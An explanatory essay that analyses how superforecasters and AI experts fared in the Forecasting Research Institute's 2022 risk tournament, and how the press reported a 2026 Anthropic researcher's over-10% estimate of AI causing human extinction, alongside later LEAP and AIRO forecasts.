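By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers, so FRI could compare superforecasters and domain experts on them. (Participants remembered 59 questions, so the 172 presumably counts each date separately.) The 38 covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. None was about extinction, because the earliest date for those forecasts was 2030.

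### AI progress surprised both groups

Some of the biggest surprises were about AI. Three questions concerned benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI models: MATH (competition problems for school pupils), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). Another question asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of each question, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The last column is calculated from the other two.

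| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off every time. Their median date for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, ten years later than it happened.

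Events forecast at 25% should happen a quarter of the time, so one such event happening doesn't make the forecast wrong. Low forecasts for four events that all happened are harder to excuse. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 500 on the experts' figures and about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters', so the results would fit the experts' forecasts about 65 times better. But all four resulted from the same improvement in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. If they are treated as a single question, using each group's average forecast, they fit the experts' forecasts only 2.5 times better. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally about AI progress should now favour the experts with between 72% and 98% confidence, depending on how closely the results were linked.

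When the Olympiad forecast is scored as a yes-or-no question, the experts did better than the superforecasters, with a Brier score of 1.67 against 1.91. Both scores are far worse than the 0.5 they would have received for answering 50%.

The Olympiad question also favoured people who expected fast progress. Forecasters had to predict the year in which an AI would succeed, so the question could be scored by 2025 only because an AI succeeded early. If none had, the question would still be open, and people who had predicted an early date would not yet have been penalised. A question about a benchmark score on a fixed date avoids this problem because it can be scored on that date whatever the result.

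Superforecasters had shown earlier signs of being too cautious about AI. In 2023 Alexander noticed that their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, while the experts' was $65 million. GPT-4 had probably already cost about $60 million to train, though estimates were uncertain.

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had also tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that superforecasters from the forecasting company Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margin. In the second year, machine learning researchers did better, while superforecasters' estimates were still too low. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself did best. In mid-2022, while FRI's tournament was under way, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for July 2023. The results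 fell near the middle of his ranges, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so forecasters in 2022 could have foreseen at least the next year of progress. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the ranking of the groups has held up since.

### Equal accuracy across all the questions

Overall, FRI found that superforecasters were about as accurate as experts scored on questions in their own fields. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

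One reason is that both groups expected climate technology to advance faster than it did, and this time the experts were further off.

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, in millions of tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

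The experts' forecast for carbon capture was 60 times too high, and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high. The superforecasters expected less change than the specialists did in both climate technology and AI, which made their forecasts more accurate than the specialists' on hydrogen but less accurate on AI. A reporter who had seen only the climate results could have written that the experts were too optimistic about their own technology and that the superforecasters had been more realistic.

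FRI compared individual participants with two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. On average, participants in both groups did no better than either algorithm. The algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. This limits what the comparison can show about extinction forecasts, because an algorithm that always predicts no change would be right about human survival every year until humans went extinct.

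The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, enough to move from the middle of the ranking to the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend. Newspapers report medians, so this is mildly reassuring about the 0.38% and 3% figures. But taking a median only reduces errors that point in different directions. When nearly everyone's forecast is too low, as on the AI benchmarks, the median is too low as well.

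Both groups easily beat the educated members of the public whom FRI had also asked. The public's typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. So knowledge or skill did help, even if it didn't separate the superforecasters from the experts.

FRI sorted the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the long-run risks to see whether the more accurate ones saw more or less danger. This was the most important question for the gap between superforecasters and experts. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

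This result is also easy to overstate. A score on 38 questions, many about things that barely changed, is a noisy measure of skill, and noise makes a real correlation look weaker. FRI concluded only that short-run accuracy gives limited evidence so far about whose long-run estimates to believe. A correlation based only on the AI questions would be more relevant, but it would depend on a few closely linked results.

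Still, the scores make the superforecasters' near-zero estimates weaker evidence that the risk is overblown. On questions about these same dangers and technologies, neither the superforecasters nor the experts were more accurate.

### "They were all wrong"

Matthews, who had looked forward to these scores in 2023, returned to the tournament in Vox on 5 September 2025, under a headline that called it a test of experts' forecasts of AI progress and ended "They were all wrong."

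The headline is a roughly fair description of the AI forecasts, since neither group gave even one of the four results a probability of 50%. But it leaves out the most important thing about the error, which is its direction. The same four words would fit forecasts that were too high equally well. Many readers will have heard for years that AI is overhyped, and some would assume that the experts had expected too much.

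The direction of the errors also affects which of the three readings the evidence supports. Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters did so by more, which gives a reader reason to expect faster progress than either group predicted and to give the experts somewhat more weight on this subject. The headline by itself suggests that nobody knows, which would be a reasonable conclusion if the forecasts had been scattered on both sides of the truth.

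The word "all" in the headline obscures that difference between the groups and the fact that they tied across the full set of questions. The headline also presents the tournament as a test of forecasts about AI. FRI had also scored forecasts about weapons and energy, and readers who don't hear about those can't know that the superforecasters were sometimes right to be cautious.

The article's opening is more careful. Matthews describes a conversation between François Chollet, who created a well-known test of general intelligence in AI and is known for deflating bold predictions, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Chollet had come to expect human-level AI sooner, while Patel had become more pessimistic that AI models would soon learn on the job as people do. Both were well informed and reasonable, and Matthews wondered how someone who knew less than either could work out who was right. He called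 FRI's work one of the most promising ways of resolving such disagreements, or "at least adjudicating" them.

This again applies the puzzle reading, here to the speed of AI progress. FRI's scores help with Matthews's starting question, since they show that people underestimated progress on several tests between 2022 and 2025. They help much less with the disagreement his earlier articles were about. Chollet and Patel were discussing when powerful AI might arrive, and a person can revise their view on that without revising their view on whether it would kill anyone.

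Vox introduced the tournament under the subheading "The forecaster wars, three years in", but neither the superforecasters nor the experts were more accurate overall on the 38 questions.

Few other outlets seem to have reported the study. Ground News, a site that groups different outlets' versions of the same story, lists two articles on its page *A Tournament Tried to Test How Well Experts Could Forecast AI Progress*, and both are copies of Matthews's. This is only weak evidence, because such sites miss articles. A search found no other newspaper or magazine report of the scores, and no report that declared superforecasters discredited.

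### Whether the scores discredit the superforecasters

Among people who had reported on the tournament, Matthews came closest to making that argument, in a 2026 essay called *The AI people have been right a lot*. He had left journalism by then, and now works for the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which paid for FRI's 2024 follow-up study. He recalls attending an effective altruism conference in 2015 and writing in Vox that the movement's preoccupation with AI could be a serious wrong turn. He says he was obviously wrong, and that he now trusts the people who were predicting transformative AI a decade ago "much, much more". He cites Ajeya Cotra and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, whose predictions at the end of 2024 for AI in 2025 were very accurate, though they underestimated how much money AI companies would make.

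The essay doesn't mention the tournament, and Matthews calls his new rule blunt. He also writes that the people he met in 2015 were right that AI might become hugely important, but that they disagreed then, and still do, about how dangerous it is. A story about discredited superforecasters would need the same distinction, because someone can be right about AI's importance and wrong about its danger, or the reverse.

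A simple formula separates the two beliefs. If AI can cause extinction only once it is very advanced, then

chance of extinction from AI = chance that advanced AI arrives × chance of extinction if it does.

Benchmark scores are mainly evidence about whether and when advanced AI will arrive. The share of the gap that faster progress could close depends on how likely each group would consider extinction if it were sure that advanced AI was coming.

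In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070 and estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. AGI here meant cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. According to Hadshar, this assumption raised the superforecasters' median from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The starting figures differ from the tournament's 0.38% and 3% because not everyone took the survey. It had answers from 78 superforecasters and, depending on the question, 21 or 23 experts.

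On the assumption that AGI is developed, the experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters', compared with about nine times without that assumption, but the gap between the two groups grew from 1.8 to 5 percentage points.

The formula also works in reverse. Dividing 0.225% by 1% suggests that superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at about 22.5%, and the same calculation gives about 33% for the experts. Readers can then replace one of a group's beliefs with the other group's while keeping the rest fixed.

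| | Chance of AGI by 2070 | Chance of extinction if it arrives | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 22.5% | 1% | 0.225% |
| Superforecasters who adopt the experts' view of AGI's arrival | 33% | 1% | 0.33% |
| Superforecasters who adopt the experts' view of its danger | 22.5% | 6% | 1.35% |
| AI experts | 33% | 6% | 2% |

If the benchmark results persuaded superforecasters that the experts had been right about AGI's arrival, their estimate of extinction risk would rise by about a tenth of a percentage point. Agreeing with the experts about how dangerous AGI would be would raise it by more than one point. On these figures, most of the gap between the groups comes from their different views of what advanced AI would do.

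If AI progress instead convinced superforecasters that AGI was certain by 2070, their estimate would rise to 1%, still only half of what the experts gave without assuming AGI. The same news would also raise the experts' estimate, because they weren't certain of AGI either.

The calculation is rough because it divides one median by another and assumes there is no risk from AI unless AGI arrives by 2070. FRI also asked participants to assume that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The medians were then 1% for superforecasters and 3% for experts, a multiple of three. But solving the formula for the probability of such a year by 2070 gives as much as 67% for the experts, who had put it at 25% by 2100 in the tournament. The safest conclusion is that assuming advanced AI reduces the multiple from about nine to between three and six, depending on what "advanced"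 means.

A more basic problem with the survey is that its question about AGI, as Hadshar quotes it, was about the chance of human extinction, with no requirement that AI be the cause. The answers, 1% and 6%, are the same as the medians that superforecasters and experts in all fields gave in the tournament for extinction from any cause. That may be a coincidence, but if participants took the wording literally, some of the fourfold increase comes from the broader question and not from the assumption that AGI had arrived.

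FRI's 2024 follow-up study supports the same conclusion without relying on this survey. The sources of disagreement Rosenberg and colleagues list include the timing of advanced AI, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, and whether killing everyone would remain difficult for them. Scores on a mathematics test cannot settle the last two questions.

The superforecasters' habit of starting from the historical record may explain why they expected slow progress in AI. A critic could argue that if the same habit explains why they think extinction so unlikely, its failure on AI progress is a reason to distrust it on AI danger. This is a fair argument, and probably the best one for thinking the scores should change the debate. But the habit may also have helped them forecast carbon capture and hydrogen. The scores don't show whether human extinction is more like a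 mathematics benchmark, where the past was a poor guide, or like a technology whose promoters kept expecting a breakthrough.

The next test of the groups' expectations about AGI will come in 2030. One tournament question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligent AI, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and domain experts at 9%. If he does, the experts' forecast will have been closer, but the groups may still disagree about whether AGI is likely to kill anyone.

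### A survey that assumed faster progress

A small survey from August 2025 tested more directly whether faster AI progress would bring the two groups' views closer. METR, whose tests had supplied the best crux in FRI's 2024 study, ran the survey with FRI. They asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed before 2029, and what would happen to society if it did (METR, 2025).

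They measured speed by the growth of "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much power for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold. Progress would count as three times faster if effective compute grew as much in a two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

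The experts' median probability for this was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. METR then asked both groups to suppose that, by 2027, tests had shown AI systems outperforming human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median rose only to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%, so this evidence would have almost ended their disagreement about the speed of progress.

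The groups remained far apart on the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters' medians were all below 0.5%, and the experts' were all above 18%, at least 36 times as high. When asked to suppose that progress had become three or even ten times faster, both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, so the gap remained. The superforecasters had started so low that even a large relative increase added little to their estimates.

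In their written reasons, the experts mostly assumed that a tripling of speed would mean AGI, and that AGI would transform energy use. Superforecasters were divided on whether the tripling would mean AGI. They also doubted that even AGI could change energy use so quickly or cause a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, because of physical limits and because people would intervene. Part of the remaining disagreement may therefore have been about what the hypothetical scenario meant.

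METR called the survey a pilot and the results suggestive. The experts had technical experience in AI or experience forecasting it, and only one of the eight had a doctorate in computer science. Participants' answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude, so replacing a few participants could have changed the medians a great deal. The survey is better evidence of why the groups disagree than of how large the gap is.

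The survey is also usually cited as the source of a newer, lower estimate from superforecasters, a 0.15% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. METR's published summary doesn't include this figure. People who quote it attribute it to FRI's longer write-up, where they say a footnote explains that participants gave an intuitive impression of the risk rather than a detailed forecast. If so, it would be a mistake to report 0.15% as an update of the tournament's 0.38%, or as a sign that superforecasters became less worried as AI improved. The 0.38% figure is the median of 88 people who had months to consider it, and the newer one would be the median of at most ten people's first impressions.

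## September 2026: reporting of an Anthropic researcher's 10% estimate

Each of FRI's studies had attracted only a few news stories. In September 2026, two posts on the social network X led within a day to coverage of the chance of human extinction in newspapers and on the evening news.

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote the first post. He announced his resignation from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), though other outlets gave the day as Sunday or Wednesday. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and that both companies were gambling with everyone's lives.

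The estimate came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Hubinger wrote that Coxon, who had given no probability, was correct, and put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

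FOX LA, in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, also reported that Hubinger thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. His figure therefore combines the chance that superintelligence arrives by 2036 with the chance that it then kills everyone. If he thought its arrival was 50% likely, the second chance would have to be above 20%, while at 90% about 11% would be enough. The stories didn't quote him on the size of either chance, so readers couldn't tell whether he disagreed with less worried forecasters about the speed of AI progress or about its danger.

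### "Within the next decade" becomes "by 2030"

Several writers combined the number from Hubinger's post with the date from Coxon's. Hubinger had given a different date, and Coxon's post didn't include a number.

Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, an article on the site Auton AI News, gave the wrong date in the headline but reported Hubinger's estimate correctly in the opening summary. *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), an Irish Times column published on 21 September, also used the wrong date and asked whether it was still worth investing in a pension. Its subheading put the odds of humans still existing by 2030 at "almost 90 per cent".

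*Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (Leong, 2026) gave the correct date but attributed the warning to the wrong person. Hubinger, the safety researcher who talked about the next decade, had not quit, and the man who quit had worked on training models. *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026), written for Scripps News, used the phrase "within the decade", which could mean by 2030 or by 2036. Fortune (2026) kept the two claims separate, quoting Coxon on the end of the decade and then giving Hubinger's estimate with its own deadline.

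The mistake overstates the near-term risk. If the risk were exactly 10% over ten years and the same every year, it would be about 1% a year, or roughly 4.4% by the end of 2030. Assigning the whole 10% to that shorter period raises the yearly risk to about 2.4%. The real discrepancy is probably larger, because Hubinger was worried about systems that nobody had built yet, which suggests he would put less of the risk in the first few years.

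### Whose estimates the stories gave

The American news site Axios covered the posts most heavily. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) quoted Coxon, Hubinger and a third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, who wrote that extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years". But the article also said that nobody was warning of an imminent high-level threat.

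A second story, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), mentioned Hubinger alongside better-known people. It reported Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%, Elon Musk's of up to 20%, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

Axios' explainer, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, covered the widest range of views, from Yann LeCun, who thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, to Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99.99%. It warned that people use "doom" to mean different things and that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. It also quoted Hinton calling such estimates, including his own, wild guesses. It omitted Hubinger's figure and said instead that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance", which could mean one in ten or one in a billion.

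| Story | Whose estimates | Superforecasters or tournament | On reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, first report | Hubinger | None | The warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise" |
| Axios, second story | Hubinger, Hinton, Musk, Amodei | None | Inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for "enormous uncertainty" |
| Axios, explainer | Yampolskiy, LeCun, Musk, Amodei, Hinton, and a survey of experts | None | No scientific way to determine the odds |
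| FOX LA | Hubinger | None | Nothing |

Axios's explanation that 10% can mean "enormous uncertainty" is helpful, and a reporter could test it by asking Hubinger for estimates for two more dates, since FRI asked its participants for three. Someone who has made a forecast should give a higher number for each later date, while someone who uses 10% to mean "I have no idea" will probably give much the same answer for 2030, 2036 and 2100.

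The survey in the explainer asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. According to the University of Queensland (2026), whose researchers worked on it, the experts thought 18 of these were more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody took action. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, about one in 8,000 of the world's population, or more than $100 billion in financial losses. In FRI's 2022 tournament, a catastrophe had to kill one in ten people. Because the survey also produced a figure of 10%, a reader who saw its chart next to the extinction story could easily have concluded, wrongly, that hundreds of experts agreed with Hubinger.

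Semafor presented a warning about losing control of AI as confirmation of the researcher's warning about extinction. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. Such a loss could lead to extinction, but it isn't the same event. In the post that Axios quoted, Christiano wrote that after a loss of control "most people could die".

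Even specialists mix up these outcomes. In *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute described Amodei's 25% as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades and linked to Axios's report of the interview. But Axios quoted him talking about things going "really, really badly", not about extinction.

Under the headline *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, Tom's Hardware called the probability slightly less than the odds that the New York Jets, a football team, would reach the 2026 playoffs. The joke conveys to many American readers how large 10% is. It also compares a guess about an unprecedented event with odds that people can base on decades of results and check within months.

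### Why editors printed the warnings

Explaining their decision, Axios's editors called the warnings vague and impossible to assess, but believed readers, especially members of Congress and federal officials, needed to know that the people creating AI thought catastrophe was possible. They also argued that it would be reckless to ignore employees who see models before the public does.

The first reason is sound whether or not the estimate is right. It is news when a senior researcher at a leading AI company believes his industry may kill everyone, just as it is news when a bank executive fears a crash. Politicians soon responded, too. Lichtenberg's (2026) Fortune article, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reported that Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days, and that a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on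 superintelligence.

Access to unreleased models is a weaker reason to trust the number. Employees with access have better information about how fast AI is improving, so their views on when superintelligence might arrive should be more accurate. They learn much less from it about whether superintelligence would kill people, because none of them has seen a superintelligence. Superforecasters and AI experts in FRI's studies disagreed mostly about that danger.

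Marks added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, possibly because they know more. Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most worried about safety, as Fortune (2026) noted in an earlier report on the resignation, so it may also attract and promote people who already take extinction seriously. The same selection problem affects the tournament's AI experts, many of whom had links to effective altruism.

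Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a possible valuation of $2 trillion, and some critics suspected marketing. They told Axios that AI companies exaggerate the power of their products to raise their value and invite regulation that protects them from competitors. But according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon left two months before he would have gained ownership of his Anthropic shares, so he no longer stood to profit from a higher valuation. This makes his sincerity more believable. It doesn't do the same for Hubinger, who still worked at the company and had supplied the number. Even a sincere forecast can be far too high or too low.

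The posts also made news because of the size of their audience. PBS NewsHour reported more than 70 million views for Coxon's post on 9 September, and Fortune reported more than 150 million a day later. Lichtenberg compared these figures with those for earlier warnings that made much the same argument. Jan Leike's post when he left OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in two days.

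Lichtenberg offered two explanations for the difference. Public opinion had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, which gave Coxon a more receptive audience. The warning may also have spread through an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. As he noted, true and false claims can both spread this way, so the size of the audience is not evidence of how large the risk is.

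This fits badly with Lichtenberg's opening, where he wrote that "the wisdom of crowds is speaking loudly". That phrase normally refers to the accuracy of many independent guesses combined, and people who share a post they have just seen are not guessing independently. The median of a forecasting group is closer to what the phrase means, but his article, like the four in the table, didn't include one.

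### What the missing forecasts would have added

The tournament had no question about 2036, but anyone who gives extinction by 2050 a 1.1% chance can't consistently give extinction by 2036 a higher one.

| Chance of extinction from AI | By 2030 | By 2036 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | – | More than 10% | – | – |
| AI experts' median, 2022 | 0.02% | – | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters' median, 2022 | 0.0001% | – | 0.03% | 0.38% |

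Hubinger's estimate is at least nine times as high as the AI experts' median and more than 300 times as high as the superforecasters'. With the mistaken date of 2030, it would be 500 times and 100,000 times as high. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* also gives the 2030 figures, and an editor who had looked them up would have had a strong reason to check the date.

These stories didn't tell readers how far Hubinger's estimate was from those of people with a record of accurate forecasting, or from those of other AI experts. The second omission is arguably worse, because a reader who hears 10% from the head of alignment science at a leading company will probably assume that experts in general think something similar. But the tournament's AI experts gave a median of 3% for a period almost eight times as long. In the much larger 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median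 was 5% within a century, for an outcome that included severe disempowerment as well as extinction.

Estimates from famous people don't represent the views of AI experts in general. Four of the five people in Axios's explainer gave estimates reaching 10% or more, but only a quarter of the tournament's AI experts gave 12% or more, and most were well below that. Reporters quote people such as Yampolskiy and LeCun because their views are unusually strong, so a range built from their estimates will nearly always run from almost zero to almost certain.

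The tournament would also have helped readers judge LeCun's comparison with nuclear war, since superforecasters agreed with him about catastrophes but not about extinction.

A reporter could have given both medians and explained their limitations in a sentence or two. The forecasts predated ChatGPT, and both groups turned out to have underestimated AI progress, so a story that used 0.38% to correct Hubinger would have given that figure too much authority.

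On 11 September, three days after the posts, the Forecasting Research Institute cited newer estimates from experts. Their median for a catastrophe caused by AI was 0.3% for 2030, rising to 2% for 2050. These experts had seen far more of recent AI than the tournament's participants had, and their estimates were still far below 10%.

### Should insiders give numbers at all?

Some commentators objected to giving a probability at all. In the blog post *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, software engineer Gold (2026) argued that a percentage implies both expertise and evidence. During the COVID-19 pandemic, he wrote, epidemiologists could study earlier outbreaks, but people estimating the risk of extinction from AI have no equivalent. He added that Hubinger had graduated from college in 2019 and that journalists were likely to mistake a personal belief for an expert estimate.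 Harford (2026) made a similar complaint about made-up numbers the following month in *The problem with P(doom)*.

Gold is right about how people hear the number, and he advises warning the public without one. Coxon had already done this in a post that said only "could", and it frightened more people than any percentage had. Readers could not tell whether he meant one chance in three or one in a thousand, and writers soon used Hubinger's number instead. Hubinger's estimate may be badly wrong, but it is specific enough for someone to compare it with other forecasts and disagree.

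### Not-Ship charts the tournament

Amanda Shendruk did use the tournament in Not-Ship, her newsletter that explains the news through charts. On 16 September, she called the 10% estimate "a hunch with a percent sign" and wrote that most reporting on it was missing something important.

Shendruk began with a table of individuals' estimates, from "more than 0%" for Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to more than 95% for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. She then charted the estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 that AI experts, superforecasters, other experts and the public gave FRI. She reported that answers in nearly every group ranged from 0% to about 75%, and marked each group's median. The highest median, 4.75%, came from the generalists who study long-run risks.

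Shendruk's readers, unlike those of Axios and FOX LA, could therefore see that the typical answer in every group was less than half of Hubinger's figure, even though the groups were forecasting most of a century and he was forecasting ten years. Shendruk didn't draw that comparison. She also changed his deadline, first quoting "within the next decade" correctly and then, a few lines later, describing his figure as the chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030.

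She used the chart to argue that, if people are making these numbers up, we should expect them to vary widely. That is true, but people who have seen different evidence will also give widely varying estimates, so the chart is consistent with her conclusion but doesn't support it over the alternatives.

The range from 0% to 75% also makes the groups look more alike than they were, because a single person can set each end. Three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less, while a quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more. If everyone had been guessing at random, the two groups would be unlikely to differ so consistently. Something influenced their answers, though it could have been a shared bias as easily as knowledge.

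Shendruk rejected the idea that combining forecasts makes them more reliable, because it turns "a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number". She is right if the forecasts have no basis, but on the tournament questions that had been scored by 2025, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical participant's. Her claim that "expert guesses aren't better than yours or mine" is too broad, because the typical member of the public scored worse than about 97% of participants on the same questions. None of those questions was about extinction.

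The best support for her view was FRI's finding that the public's estimates fell sharply once people saw the odds of other rare events, which the chart didn't include. A chart of everyone's answers can't show this, because a hunch and a carefully reasoned forecast look the same on it. To tell them apart, she would have needed to show people's answers before and after they received new information, or how well they had done on questions with known answers.

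Shendruk relied on Narayanan and Kapoor for the claim that forecasters have no special knowledge of the risk. Like them, she went further. She wrote that when people in the industry warn of extinction, someone is probably benefiting from the hype, and that the warnings distract from harm AI is already doing. As evidence of that harm, she charted reports from the AI Incident Database, which has collected more than 1,600 cases, including a self-driving car that hit a child and a fraud that cost an 86-year-old woman nearly $1 million. She admitted that the data were very imprecise and incomplete, but thought they still gave a general picture. She didn't consider whether the forecasts on her other chart might also give a general picture despite being imprecise.

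## Autumn 2026: new forecasts and a renewed argument over whom to believe

Shendruk said that nothing since the 2022 tournament had matched its scale, but the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) already had more forecasters. LEAP produced the estimates FRI cited on 11 September, a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Shendruk's claim was easier to defend if scale meant depth of discussion, since the tournament's participants argued with each other for months and LEAP is a series of surveys.

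### LEAP's experts

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) began LEAP in the summer of 2025 and plans to run it for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the general public. One of the first surveys, reported in FRI's *Wave 2* (2025), included 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 97 researchers at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. In the tournament, only 29 AI experts had answered the extinction question.

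The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked about catastrophe in the ninth survey, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe much as the tournament did, as the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. For the forecasts, AI had to be the direct cause of the deaths. FRI also asked for forecasts under different assumptions about how fast AI would progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one, it equals or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

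| LEAP experts' median chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| With no assumption about speed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

According to FRI's summary, rapid progress makes a catastrophe roughly five times as likely as slow progress does. That is correct for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the multiple is more than 12. Speed may not account for the whole difference, because a world where AI advances rapidly may also have weaker regulation or fiercer competition, and either could raise the risk.

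In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first.

Anyone reporting LEAP's results has to read the questions closely, because even the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) presented one incorrectly. The question asked panellists to predict other people's judgments. After readers of FRI's post *Introducing LEAP* pointed out the error, FRI corrected both the post and the report.

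### AIRO's AI models

On 11 September, three days after Hubinger's post, FRI launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a website that publishes forecasts made by AI models. It uses the four eligible models that score highest on an index of general ability from the research group Epoch AI, with only one from each model family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

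The models make new forecasts every week, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). Each model searches the web, selects what to read and submits its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. FRI publishes the individual forecasts and their median.

AIRO defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population and has AI as its "proximate cause". In the first published forecasts, from 10 September, the Forecasting Research Institute gave the models' median as 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100.

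The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, and neither of those could be above 7.5%, so every forecast except Opus 5's must have been at least 4.5%.

AIRO also tracks smaller harms, some of which should be observable well before 2050. One of its thresholds is an AI-related incident that causes 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. FRI also asks the models how their forecasts would change if AI improved faster than expected. When each model assumed a level of AI ability that it gave only a one-in-four chance of being exceeded by March 2027, its forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42. Applying that factor to the median would raise it from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

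### Whether experts are still the worried group

The definitions are similar enough to put the new forecasts beside the tournament's.

| Median chance of an AI catastrophe | Forecast made | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI experts | 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
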